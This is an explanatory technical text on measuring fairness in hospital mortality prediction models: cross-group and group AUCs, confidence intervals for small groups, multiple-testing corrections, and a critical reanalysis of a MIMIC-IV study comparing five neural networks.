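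Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed a measure for such pairs, the cross-group AUC, which they call xAUC. For groups a and b,

xAUC(a, b) = the chance that a random patient from a who died scored above a random survivor from b.

The calculation is the same as for a group AUC, except that the deaths come from one group and the survivors from another. In the example, xAUC(A, B) is 1 and xAUC(B, A) is 0. Kallus and Zhou subtract the second from the first to get the xAUC disparity, which here is 1, the largest possible value. *FairPOT* (2025) uses the absolute difference, which does not show which group is at a disadvantage.

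Kallus and Zhou also proved that the overall AUC is a weighted average of all the group and cross-group AUCs:

overall AUC = sum over all a and b of (share of deaths in a) × (share of survivors in b) × xAUC(a, b),

where xAUC(a, a) is simply the AUC of group a. In the example each weight is ½ × ½, so the overall AUC is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. The formula also explains how the income model could have an overall AUC above its AUC for either sex. It must have ordered pairs of a man and a woman correctly more often than pairs of the same sex.

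The choice of measure mattered in a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. When the news organization ProPublica accused it of racial bias, the company behind it replied partly by pointing to similar AUCs for Black and White defendants. Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on the COMPAS data to give higher scores to people less likely to reoffend. Its AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among White defendants, which seems to slightly favour Black defendants. But Black defendants who did not reoffend outscored White defendants who committed a violent offence in only 60% of pairs, compared with 81% when the races were reversed.

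They found a milder case in medicine, using data from the Framingham heart study. A model of ten-year heart disease risk had an AUC of 0.768 for both men and women. The model scored men who developed the disease above women who did not in 79.5% of pairs, but scored women who developed it above men who did not in 73.7%.

An accurate model can still have a low cross-group AUC. Suppose every patient over 78 really is at higher risk than every patient under 55. A model with exactly the right probabilities would then score every young patient who died below every old survivor, for a cross-group AUC of 0. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when outcome rates differ, calling the disparity unfair requires a further assumption about which people should face equal chances of being misranked. Cross-group AUCs are therefore hard to interpret for age bands. They are more useful for groups with similar death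 rates, such as Black and White patients in this cohort (5.9% and 6.6%), but an auditor would still need to check the predicted risks against the observed deaths.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, developed similar measures for models that detect abusive online comments. For mortality, their "background positive, subgroup negative" AUC pairs deaths outside a group with survivors inside it. A low value means the group's survivors tend to score too high, which leads to false alarms. The "background negative, subgroup positive" AUC pairs deaths inside the group with survivors outside it, and a low value suggests missed deaths. For group B in the example, the first AUC is 1 and the second is 0, so the problem is missed deaths.

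Some differences between groups' scores do not affect any of these AUCs. Suppose the patients who died scored 0.7 in one group and 0.9 elsewhere, and all survivors scored below 0.5. Every AUC is 1, but a threshold of 0.8 would miss every death in that group. Borkan and colleagues therefore also use the average equality gap, which compares the scores of patients who died in the group with those of patients who died outside it. The gap is zero when a patient from either set is equally likely to have the higher score. It can therefore also be zero when one group's scores are more spread out around the same average.

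A drawback of cross-group AUCs is that comparing every group with every other group of the same attribute would add 42 figures per model to the 16 group AUCs of Meng and colleagues. Pfohl and colleagues reduced the number by comparing each group with all other patients combined, much as Borkan and colleagues had done. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposed a single figure per group, the gAUC. It covers every pair of one patient with the outcome and one without it, provided at least one of them belongs to the group.

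In a test set of 166,088 people, PREVENT, an equation that predicts cardiovascular disease, had almost the same ordinary group AUC for Hispanic and non-Hispanic people (0.781 and 0.777). Its gAUC, however, was 0.710 for Hispanic people and 0.785 for non-Hispanic people. The model was therefore worse at ranking Hispanic people against everyone else than at ranking them among themselves.

The gAUC should accompany the group AUC rather than replace it, because a small group's gAUC depends very little on ranking within the group. If a group makes up 3% of patients, as Asian patients do in the MIMIC-IV cohort, and has the same death rate as everyone else, only about 1.5% of the pairs in its gAUC have both members in the group. The gAUC would hardly change even if the ranking within the group were worthless. In Wang and colleagues' results, the gAUC for people with public insurance was 0.825, although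 their group AUC was only 0.676.

### The computation in pseudocode

The pseudocode below computes the group AUCs, the cross-group AUCs and the three summary figures for one model, using test patients only. It keeps groups without an AUC in the output to show when the minimum and macro-average leave groups out. It computes cross-group AUCs only within an attribute because groups from different attributes, such as women and Medicare patients, overlap. Looping over every pair of patients is slow for large groups, but Kallus and Zhou note that the faster sorting routines for the ordinary AUC also work for the cross-group version.

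```
function pair_auc(deaths, survivors):        # two lists of scores
    if either list is empty: return undefined
    points = 0
    for each d in deaths:
        for each s in survivors:
            if d > s:  add 1 to points
            if d = s:  add 0.5 to points
    return points / (count(deaths) × count(survivors))

for each attribute:                          # ethnicity, gender, age ...
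    for each group g in attribute:
        deaths[g]    = scores of patients in g who died
        survivors[g] = scores of patients in g who survived
        size[g]      = count(deaths[g]) + count(survivors[g])
        auc[g]       = pair_auc(deaths[g], survivors[g])

    for each ordered pair of different groups (g, h) in attribute:
        xauc[g, h]   = pair_auc(deaths[g], survivors[h])

valid          = all groups whose auc is defined
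minimum        = lowest auc[g] among valid
macro_average  = sum of auc[g] over valid / count(valid)
smallest_group = auc[g] for the g with the lowest size[g]

report size, number of deaths and auc for every group,
       every xauc, and the three summary figures
```

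## How far a small group's AUC can be trusted

A group's AUC on a test set is an estimate. A different random split, or admissions from different years, would have given a different figure, and in a small group the difference could have been large. The standard error measures this variation. It is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the AUC that an unlimited number of similar patients would give. For a mortality model, it depends mainly on how many patients in the group died, and much less on the group's total size.

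### The standard error of a group's AUC

A widely used formula comes from Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*:

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (D − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (S − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (D × S) }

- A is the group's AUC.
- D is the number of the group's test patients who died, and S is the number who survived.
- Q₁ is the chance that two randomly chosen patients who died both scored above one randomly chosen survivor.
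- Q₂ is the chance that one randomly chosen patient who died scored above two randomly chosen survivors.

The formula includes Q₁ and Q₂ because pairs that share a patient are not independent. If a model gives a very low score to one patient who died, it misranks that patient against nearly every survivor. Anyone with the patients' scores can calculate Q₁ and Q₂ directly, while someone with only a published AUC can use the approximations Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A), which assume that the scores follow a particular skewed distribution.

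For a group with 21 deaths, 229 survivors and an AUC of 0.95, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.05, 0.05 and 5.28. Dividing their sum by the 4,809 pairs and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.033. The last term makes up 98% of the sum. It grows with S, which nearly cancels the S in the denominator, so doubling the number of survivors leaves the standard error at 0.033. Doubling the number of deaths lowers it to 0.024.

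The table shows the formula's values for the five ethnicity groups in the MIMIC-IV study by Meng and colleagues. These values are calculated from the published counts and are not results of the study. The calculation assumes that a fifth of each group's deaths fell in the test set and that every group had an AUC of 0.95.

| Group | Expected deaths in the test set | Standard error | 95% interval |
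|---|---|---|---|
| White | 385 | 0.008 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Black | 47 | 0.022 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| Other | 26 | 0.030 | 0.85 to 0.98 |
| Asian | 21 | 0.033 | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Hispanic | 16 | 0.038 | 0.80 to 0.99 |

The AUC of the Hispanic group, which has the fewest deaths, is the least certain of the five.

In *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014) used simulations to test a simple 95% interval that uses the AUC and the total number of patients but ignores how many of them had the disease. It worked well when half the patients had the disease. When only one in ten did, the interval contained the true AUC in just 76% of simulations. Deaths in the MIMIC-IV cohort were rarer still, at about one patient in 13.

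### Intervals from DeLong's method and the bootstrap

An auditor who has the patients' scores doesn't need the approximations for Q₁ and Q₂. A method that Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published in 1988 estimates the standard error from the scores themselves. For each patient who died, it takes the share of survivors with a lower score. For each survivor, it takes the share of deaths with a higher score. The squared standard error is then

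(variance of the first set of shares) / D + (variance of the second set) / S.

Among the seven invented patients in the first section, the three who died rank above 4/4, 3/4 and 2/4 of the survivors. The four survivors rank below 1/3, 2/3, 3/3 and 3/3 of the deaths. The variances of these two sets of fractions are 0.0625 and 0.102, so the squared standard error of the AUC is 0.0625/3 + 0.102/4 = 0.046, and the standard error is 0.22. With so few patients, the AUC of 0.75 is almost uninformative.

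The usual way to get a 95% interval is to add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, but this works badly for high AUCs in small samples. For the group with 21 deaths, it would give an interval from 0.88 to 1.02, even though an AUC cannot exceed 1. In simulations by Kottas and colleagues with 40 patients and a true AUC of 0.9, such intervals contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time. A better method is to compute the interval for the log odds, log(A / (1 − A)), and convert its ends back to AUCs, as in the table above. In those simulations, intervals computed this way contained the true value close to 95% of the time, although the rate fell slightly short when only one patient in ten had the disease. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) found this method accurate with as few as 63 patients in total.

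The bootstrap estimates a confidence interval by repeated sampling instead of a formula. The auditor draws patients at random from the group, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The auditor then computes the AUC of this new sample. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the AUCs form the interval. Drawing deaths and survivors separately keeps the number of deaths fixed, so no sample is without deaths. The software package *pROC* draws them separately by default when bootstrapping.

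DeLong's method and the bootstrap both fail when the model ranks a group perfectly, meaning that every patient who died scored above every survivor. All the shares in DeLong's method then equal 1, and every bootstrap sample has an AUC of 1, so the interval has no width even if the group had only two deaths. The *meval* toolbox (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), which tests medical models group by group, therefore switches to an interval designed for small samples when a group has 50 patients or fewer, or an AUC of exactly 1.

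Hanley and McNeil's formula is still useful when a paper gives only AUCs and counts. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with DeLong's method on 40 drug-screening datasets and found close agreement, except in the two datasets with the fewest positive cases, 8 and 16. But the formula seems to overestimate the standard error for mortality models. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* gives an AUC of 0.881 for 272 Asian test patients in MIMIC-IV, about 33 of whom died. The bootstrap interval, 0.827 to 0.931, implies a standard error of about 0.027, while the formula gives 0.039. The formula's standard errors for the White, Black and Hispanic patients in that study are also 30% to 50% larger than the bootstrap's.

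The likely reason is that the approximations assume a skewed distribution of scores. If the scores of patients who died and those who survived instead followed two bell curves of equal width, the standard error for 21 deaths and an AUC of 0.95 would be 0.022. A reasonable range for that group's standard error is therefore 0.022 to 0.033.

### The smallest group in the MIMIC-IV study

For the smallest group, Meng and colleagues report AUCs of 0.953 with the transformer, 0.948 with the temporal convolutional network (TCN) and 0.932 with the LSTM. They give no intervals for these figures and don't name the group, but it is apparently the Asian group, with about 250 stays and 21 deaths in the test set. The calculations below again use the published counts.

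With a standard error of 0.033, an AUC of 0.95 has a 95% interval of 0.83 to 0.99. With a standard error of 0.022, the interval is 0.88 to 0.98. All three scores fall well inside both intervals. The transformer's lead over the LSTM is 0.021, which is less than either standard error. Each patient who died is in 229 of the 4,809 pairs and so accounts for up to 0.048 of the AUC. The whole lead could come from one such patient whom the transformer ranked near the top and the LSTM ranked near the middle.

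The scores for Asian patients with cancer are far less certain. If Asian patients were as common among cancer patients as in the full cohort, the test set would include about 20 of them, of whom about three died. That gives 51 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, and each death accounts for a third of the AUC. At an AUC of 0.80, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.16 and an interval of 0.35 to 0.97, though no formula is dependable with three deaths. The five published scores for this group range from 0.546 to 0.862, all inside that interval, so they provide almost no evidence about which model ranks these patients best.

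### Why the minimum AUC comes out too low

The minimum AUC across groups also tends to be too low, because a group can have the lowest estimate through sampling error as well as poor ranking of its patients. Suppose a model serves five groups equally well, with a true AUC of 0.94 in each, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest of five such errors averages 1.16 standard deviations below zero, so the expected minimum is 0.94 − 1.16 × 0.03 = 0.905. The highest estimate is too high by the same amount on average, so the expected gap between the highest and lowest estimates is 0.07.

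With 16 groups instead of five, the expected minimum AUC would be 0.887. Errors in a real audit are not independent, because the groups overlap, but the direction of the bias is the same. Small groups contribute most of the bias because their errors are largest. In the cancer patients' results, the minimum AUC for both AutoInt and the TCN is that of the smallest group.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common summaries of the differences between groups, including the gap between best and worst, and found that all of them exaggerate. They worked out the size of the error for the variance across groups:

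expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

In the example with five equal groups, the true variance is zero, but the observed variance averages 0.03² = 0.0009. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance removes this bias.

Bootstrapping such a summary needs more care, because resampling adds noise to that already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance. The 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance across groups never contained the true value of zero, even after subtracting the squared standard errors once. When they also corrected for the noise from resampling, the intervals contained zero more than 99% of the time. On census data, the uncorrected intervals suggested that a model's sensitivity differed by race and by age, but the corrected intervals were consistent with no difference.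 Their simulations used rates such as accuracy, so an auditor would have to adapt the correction for resampling noise to AUCs.

### Better estimates for small groups

An auditor can bootstrap the minimum AUC by resampling all the test patients, recomputing every group's AUC and recording the lowest each time. This accounts for overlap between groups and shows how often each group comes last. If the lowest group changes every few resamples, the auditor can't tell from the data which group is worst served. But the resampled minimum is biased downward twice, once by the original sampling and again by the resampling. In the example with five equal groups, it would average 0.891, compared with 0.905 for the observed minimum and a true value of 0.94. Adding the difference of 0.014 back to the observed minimum gives 0.919, which corrects less than half of the bias.

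Testing on more deaths would improve the estimate more than any correction, and cross-validation makes this possible without new data. The researcher divides the patients into five parts, trains five models that each leave out one part, and tests each model on the part it did not see. All 104 deaths among Asian patients would then count instead of about 21, and the standard error at an AUC of 0.95 would fall from 0.033 to about 0.015. Computing the AUC within each part and then averaging is safer, because the five models may not score patients on the same scale. The result describes the training method rather than a single model that a hospital could install.

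Another option is shrinkage, which pulls each group's AUC towards the average by an amount that depends on its standard error:

shrunken AUC = average + w × (group AUC − average), where w = T² / (T² + SE²)

and T is the standard deviation of the true AUCs across groups. Suppose T is 0.02, the average is 0.94, and a group has an AUC of 0.88 with a standard error of 0.033. Then w is 0.27 and the shrunken AUC is 0.924. Shrunken estimates are closer to the truth on average, but they can hide a small group that the model really does rank badly. They should appear next to the raw figures. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) develops a related approach, which combines Bayesian modelling with guaranteed error bounds to handle sparse groups.

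The simplest safeguard is to report no AUC for groups with fewer than a minimum number of deaths. At an AUC of 0.95, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.03 with about 26 deaths and 0.02 with about 60. Sutariya and Petersen let users of their toolbox set a minimum group size, but they count patients, which is a poor guide when deaths are rare. Lum and colleagues point out that removing small groups from the analysis may further marginalize people who are already marginalized. The auditor should therefore still list these groups with their numbers of patients and deaths, and state that the data are insufficient.

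### Comparing two models on the same group

Two models tested on the same patients share much of their luck. If the group's test set happens to include a patient whose death nobody could have foreseen, both AUCs fall. The difference between them is therefore more certain than their separate intervals suggest. For models 1 and 2,

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂),

where r is the correlation between the two AUC estimates. DeLong's method has a paired version that estimates r from the patients' scores. An auditor can also bootstrap the difference, using the same resampled patients for both models.

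For the transformer and the LSTM in the Asian group, treating the two AUCs as independent gives a standard error of 0.050 for a difference of 0.021. A paired test would give a smaller standard error, but the correlation between the two AUCs, r, would have to exceed about 0.97 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the formula overstates the errors by half, r would still have to exceed about 0.91. Meng and colleagues' paper doesn't give enough information to calculate r. *Which score best predicts new-onset AF after primary PCI in STEMI?*, a study of heart rhythm problems after a heart attack, was designed to include at least 72 events to detect a difference of 0.05 between two scores, and the Asian test group has less than a third as many.

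A paired test compares two trained models, so a significant difference can come from random choices in training rather than from the models' designs. These choices depend on a starting number called the seed, and changing it gives a somewhat different model. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* trained five variants of a model, each with five seeds, and compared the variants on data from other hospitals. Of 90 paired comparisons, 49 were significant after correction for multiple testing, but 27 of those 49 differences were smaller than 0.01, which a change of seeds alone could produce. When each variant's ensemble was re-formed 100 times from subsets of its seeds, only 4 of 20 differences on the Swiss data kept the same sign throughout.

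Those comparisons covered whole cohorts, and results for a small group will probably vary more. A claim that transformers rank Asian patients better than LSTMs do therefore needs several seeds and several random splits, with a paired comparison in each. The same patients recur across splits, so the results are not independent and their spread understates the uncertainty.

In a comparison of two groups, r is zero because the groups contain different patients. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with all the remaining patients, using the unpaired version of DeLong's method. A difference between a group's AUC and the overall AUC is slightly harder to test, because the overall AUC includes the group's patients.

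### Many comparisons and fixed tolerances

If a model has no true gaps and an auditor runs 16 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 56%. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 16 needs a p-value below about 0.3%. Holm's version, which Sutariya and Petersen use, applies that limit to the smallest p-value, then 5%/15 to the next, and so on until a p-value exceeds its limit. It gives the same protection against false alarms and misses fewer real gaps. Roy and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an audit reports.

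Correcting for multiple tests makes it even harder to find a real gap in a small group. With 21 deaths and a standard error of 0.033, the true gap between Asian and White patients must be about 0.10 for a single test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or about 0.13 with a Bonferroni correction for 16 tests. Finding "no significant difference" is then almost inevitable. Roy and colleagues note that in audits generally, finding no significant gap may mean only that the group was too small. They recommend judging each gap against the smallest one the audit could have detected.

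Some audits use a fixed tolerance instead of a test. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* flagged any group whose AUC was more than 0.03 below the overall value of 0.897, which puts the limit at 0.867. It did not flag Asian patients, whose AUC was 0.881, but their interval extends below the limit, to 0.827. It did flag patients aged 80 or over, whose AUC was 0.853. Their interval, 0.829 to 0.875, lies entirely below the overall AUC but includes the limit.

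*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (Adisa, 2026) allowed an AUC gap of up to 0.05 and concluded that all 16 groups met this standard. The largest gap was 0.030, between patients with Medicaid (0.678) and those with "Other" insurance (0.708). The paper gives no confidence intervals for the group AUCs. If both groups had the overall readmission rate of 18%, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a confidence interval for this gap of about zero to 0.07, so the data do not establish that the gap is below 0.05.

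Both 0.03 and 0.05 are conventions. A drop of 0.03 means that the model misorders three more pairs in every hundred, and whether that matters depends on how the hospital uses the scores. To claim that a gap is within a tolerance, an auditor should set the tolerance in advance and check that the whole interval falls inside it. For a group with 21 deaths and a standard error of 0.033, the interval would extend beyond a tolerance of 0.05 even if the observed gap were zero.

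## What five models scored on MIMIC-IV

Meng and colleagues trained five neural networks to predict in-hospital death from the same 24 hours of records, then computed each network's AUC in every patient group. The IMV-LSTM had the highest value on every summary figure, and they concluded that it performed best on fairness. It was also the most accurate model overall, which seems to explain most of its better result in the worst-ranked group.

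### How each model reads a stay

Four of the five are sequence models, which represent each stay as a grid of 24 hours by 164 variables. Fixed variables such as age, ethnicity and the illness flags have the same value in every hour. The four models differ in how they combine data across the hours.

The LSTM (long short-term memory) works through the grid one hour at a time and carries forward a memory, which is a list of numbers. The LSTM in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, for example, has two layers with 256 numbers each. At every hour the network updates each number in the memory:

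memory(t) = f × memory(t − 1) + i × new content(t)

The factors f and i, called gates, lie between 0 and 1. The network computes them from the current measurements and its own previous output, so a sudden drop in blood pressure can change how much of the memory it keeps and how much it adds. At hour 24, the memory retains 9% of what it held at hour 1 if f stays at 0.9, and 79% if f stays at 0.99. A third gate controls how much of the memory passes into the output, and the network typically computes the probability of death from the output at the last hour.

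A temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides small filters along the hours instead of keeping a running memory. Each filter computes a weighted sum of a few hours' values, using the same weights at every position. The filters are causal, meaning the result for hour 10 depends only on hour 10 and earlier. They are also dilated, meaning the spacing between the hours they combine doubles with each layer, from one hour to two, four and then eight. With these four layers and filters that cover three time points, the result for the last hour depends on 1 + 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 31 hours, which covers the whole day.

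The transformer compares every hour directly with every other. For each pair of hours it computes a weight, called attention, and it replaces each hour's values with a weighted average over all 24:

new values(t) = sum over all hours s of attention(t, s) × values(s)

One such step has 24 × 24 = 576 weights. A spike in heart rate at hour 3 can therefore affect the result for hour 24 in a single step, whereas an LSTM has to carry it through 21 updates. Attention ignores the order of the hours, so transformers usually add a marker for each position. The original transformer had an encoder followed by a decoder, which produced text. Meng and colleagues needed one probability per patient, so they used only the encoder.

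The IMV-LSTM (interpretable multi-variable LSTM) keeps a separate hidden state for each variable, such as heart rate or creatinine, whereas an ordinary LSTM mixes all its inputs into a single memory. It applies attention twice, first weighting the hours within each variable to summarize that variable's course, then weighting the summaries to make the prediction. Its designers call the model interpretable because researchers can inspect both sets of weights.

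AutoInt, a model designed to predict clicks on online ads, takes a single row of 409 numbers instead of the grid. Meng and colleagues reduced each of the 122 measurements to its minimum, maximum and mean, then added total urine output and the 42 fixed features. AutoInt applies attention between variables, so it can learn that low blood pressure is more dangerous when lactate is high. But its input omits the order of the measurements, so a patient whose blood pressure fell steadily from 90 to 60 has the same minimum, maximum and mean as one whose pressure rose from 60 to 90. AutoInt's scores therefore reflect a poorer input as well as a different design.

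### The scores

The table gives the overall AUC and the three summary figures, both for all patients and for those with blood cancer or metastatic cancer. The last column, overall AUC minus minimum AUC, is calculated from the published figures.

| Patients | Model | Overall AUC | Minimum AUC | Macro-average AUC | Smallest-group AUC | Overall minus minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | AutoInt | 0.900 | 0.832 | 0.897 | 0.882 | 0.068 |
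| | LSTM | 0.941 | 0.896 | 0.939 | 0.932 | 0.045 |
| | TCN | 0.937 | 0.883 | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.054 |
| | Transformer | 0.941 | 0.898 | 0.939 | 0.953 | 0.043 |
| | IMV-LSTM | 0.955 | 0.918 | 0.954 | 0.968 | 0.037 |
| Cancer | AutoInt | 0.795 | 0.546 | 0.783 | 0.546 | 0.249 |
| | LSTM | 0.842 | 0.726 | 0.830 | 0.777 | 0.116 |
| | TCN | 0.832 | 0.696 | 0.822 | 0.696 | 0.136 |
| | Transformer | 0.839 | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.823 | 0.061 |
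| | IMV-LSTM | 0.884 | 0.845 | 0.879 | 0.862 | 0.039 |

All five models have a lower AUC for cancer patients than for all patients, with gaps from 0.071 (IMV-LSTM) to 0.105 (AutoInt and the TCN). Among all patients, the macro-average is within 0.003 of the overall AUC for every model, so it adds almost no information.

The paper also has an earlier table of general performance, in which some of the overall AUCs are different.

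| Model | Precision-recall area | Overall AUC in the performance table | Overall AUC in the fairness table |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInt | 0.508 | 0.901 | 0.900 |
| LSTM | 0.660 | 0.938 | 0.941 |
| TCN | 0.666 | 0.928 | 0.937 |
| Transformer | 0.686 | 0.939 | 0.941 |
| IMV-LSTM | 0.769 | 0.955 | 0.955 |

The TCN's two values differ by 0.009, and Meng and colleagues don't explain why. They may have dropped the patients with missing attributes before the fairness audit, which would have changed the test set. But that should have changed the values for all five models, and those for AutoInt and the IMV-LSTM hardly changed. A second training run of the TCN would explain the discrepancy better. The difference is more than twice the LSTM's 0.004 lead over the TCN in the fairness table.

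All of these scores come from one random split, and none has a confidence interval. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the overall AUCs of the sequence models a standard error of about 0.006 or 0.007. The IMV-LSTM's lead of 0.014 over the LSTM and the transformer is probably real for these test patients. It is significant if the two models' AUC estimates have a correlation above roughly 0.35, which is likely when both models score the same people. The study did not test whether the lead would hold on a new split or in a new training run. The paper describes each model in only one line, so it is unclear how much tuning each received.

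### Whether the IMV-LSTM is fairer or only more accurate

Across all patients, models with a higher overall AUC have a smaller gap between overall and minimum AUC. AutoInt has the lowest overall AUC and the widest gap, followed by the TCN on both measures. The LSTM and the transformer are close together, and the IMV-LSTM has the highest overall AUC and the narrowest gap. A model with very few ranking errors has less room for a large gap, so this is roughly the pattern to expect if all five models distributed their errors between groups in the same way.

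An AUC of 0.955 means that the IMV-LSTM misorders 4.5% of pairs overall. Its minimum AUC of 0.918 means that it misorders 8.2% in its worst group, which is 1.82 times its overall rate. The ratio is also below two for the other models, at 1.68 for AutoInt, 1.73 for the transformer, 1.76 for the LSTM and 1.86 for the TCN. By this measure AutoInt is the most even of the five and the IMV-LSTM is the second least even, but the ratios are too close together to rank the models reliably.

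This doesn't make AutoInt a better choice. Its worst-ranked group has a much lower AUC than the IMV-LSTM's, and an auditor who follows Rawls would pick the IMV-LSTM, as Meng and colleagues do. But the scores don't support the further idea that something in the IMV-LSTM's design makes it treat groups more equally. In the 2021 preprint, Meng and colleagues called its predictions the "most accurate and unbiased", but its accuracy could explain most of its apparent lack of bias.

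The ranking below first place depends on the metric. The TCN's AUC in the smallest group is 0.016 higher than the LSTM's, but its minimum AUC is 0.013 lower. The TCN also has a slightly larger precision-recall area and a slightly lower overall AUC. It ranks third by smallest-group AUC and fourth by minimum AUC. The smallest group contains too few deaths to settle the ranking. Its AUC is above the overall AUC for the TCN, the transformer and the IMV-LSTM, and below it for the LSTM and AutoInt.

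Among cancer patients, one pair of models ranks differently by minimum AUC than by overall AUC. The transformer's overall AUC is 0.003 lower than the LSTM's, but its minimum across groups is 0.052 higher. This is weak evidence for preferring attention over recurrence for these patients, because the test set has at most about 117 deaths among them, spread across five ethnic groups, four age bands and other groups, and the two minima may come from different groups.

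Meng and colleagues judged the models to be generally fair, partly because the largest AUC gap was at most 0.08 among all patients and 0.11 among those with cancer. Both numbers come from a figure that summarizes the group AUCs over all five models, which can hide a bad result from any one of them. A hospital would install a single model, so its patients would be affected by that model's gap. The AUC of a model's best group cannot be lower than its macro-average, so the macro-average minus the lowest group AUC is a lower bound on the gap between its best and worst groups. For cancer patients, this bound is 0.237 for AutoInt and 0.126 for the TCN, both larger than 0.11.

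### Gaps by age, ethnicity, gender and insurance

The gap is clearest for age. All five models ranked patients under 55 better than older patients, both in the full cohort and among patients with cancer. Meng and colleagues also found that the lowest group AUC for each attribute was much higher for ethnicity and gender than for age, marital status and insurance. The minimum AUC in the table therefore belongs to a group defined by one of those last three attributes, most likely patients aged 78 or over.

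If the oldest band does have the minimum in all five models, its AUC averages 0.885, and a gap of 0.08 would put the youngest band at about 0.965. The age gap is the best-supported finding in the audit because the oldest band should have roughly 160 to 320 deaths in the test set, which makes the standard error of its AUC about 0.012 to 0.016. AutoInt's gap of 0.068 is at least four times that standard error, and the IMV-LSTM's gap of 0.037 is more than twice it.

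The paper seems to contradict itself on ethnicity. It describes a difference as more pronounced for ethnicity than for other attributes, then in the next sentence calls all the models quite fair across ethnic groups. The first statement directly follows a comparison of all patients with cancer patients, so "the difference" probably means the increase in the AUC gap between the full cohort and the cancer patients. The published scores fit this reading. Averaged over the five models, the AUC in the full cohort is 0.937 for the smallest group, apparently Asian patients, and 0.935 for everyone. Among cancer patients, the averages are 0.741 for the smallest group and 0.838 for everyone, a difference of 0.10, which is close to the reported maximum of 0.11.

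The models ranked patients about equally well across ethnic groups in the full cohort, and a wide gap appeared only among cancer patients. That gap probably depends on about three deaths in the smallest group.

Meng and colleagues report small deviations for gender and insurance. The insurance result is hard to reconcile with the finding that the lowest AUC by insurance was well below the lowest by gender. If the public insurance group did have a lower AUC, the difference could reflect the age gap, since most of its patients have Medicare.

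The study also found that Black patients were less likely than average to receive breathing support, and received it for a shorter time. Single patients received less of it than married ones, and older patients received more than younger ones. Meng and colleagues warn that they can't separate discrimination from differences in medical need. These treatment differences also affect the models' inputs, which include ventilator settings such as pressure and the volume of each breath. Patients who never go on a ventilator have no such values, so the models use averages instead. In the full cohort, this did not produce a wide AUC gap between ethnic groups.

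The study did not audit the models by language, although language was an input to all five and among the 50 most important features in four. Of the 4,242 patients in the cohort not recorded as English speakers, 348 (8.2%) died. About 70 of those deaths should fall in the test set, more than for any ethnic group except White patients, so the AUC for these patients would have been one of the more precise figures in the study.

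### Which inputs the models relied on

To find out what drove the predictions, Meng and colleagues applied eleven methods that score each input's importance. Some measure how steeply the predicted risk changes as an input changes. Others blank out an input and measure how much the prediction changes. The methods give different scores, and nobody knows the true importance of each input, so the researchers tested the methods with a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain). They replaced the 10% of inputs that a method ranked highest with uninformative averages, retrained the model, and measured how far its performance fell. They then repeated this with the top 20%, and so on. Performance should fall quickly if the method has identified the most important inputs.

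ArchDetect was the best method for finding the inputs that each of the five models relied on. The transformer's AUC averaged about 0.78 over the removal steps when ArchDetect chose which inputs to remove, and about 0.92 when the choice was random. The attention weights that make the IMV-LSTM interpretable were a poor guide to the inputs it used. Removing inputs by those weights gave an average AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.92 for random removal and 0.81 for ArchDetect.

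ArchDetect's rankings were similar for all five models, and any two sequence models shared most of their top 50 features. Together, the models' top 50s included 26 of the 37 inputs that doctors' established severity scores use, and 39 that those scores leave out, mostly laboratory values, illness flags and demographic features. Only the IMV-LSTM had lactate in its top 50. Lactate is a blood marker that rises when tissues get too little oxygen, so its inclusion may partly explain the model's higher accuracy. The other four models put more weight on illness flags. The transformer's top 50, for example, included the flag for heart rhythm disorders, which was set for 178 patients, only one of whom died.

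Meng and colleagues then used four of the models to compare feature importance between groups. The ethnicity feature was most important for White patients, the gender feature for men and the age feature for patients aged 78 or over. They find the age result intuitive, since old age is a strong signal of risk, but the ethnicity result harder to explain. They conclude in the journal version that high performance might come from unfair use of demographic features.

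How ethnicity is coded could explain some of this pattern. Ethnicity is one of the 164 features, so the sequence models presumably receive it as a single code number. Several of the methods, including integrated gradients and DeepLift, multiply their result by the difference between a patient's value and a reference value. If the codes follow alphabetical order, "White" has the highest number of the eight ethnicity categories and "M" has a higher number than "F". White patients, men and the oldest patients would then tend to get larger importance scores because their values are larger. The paper does not give the codes, and some of the other methods don't multiply this way, so the coding can explain at most part of the pattern. Representing each category as its own yes-or-no input would remove the problem.

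ArchDetect has a different weakness. It starts from an imaginary patient with every input set to zero, restores one input to its real value, and records the change in the output:

importance = [(output with one input restored − output with all inputs at zero) / value of that input]²

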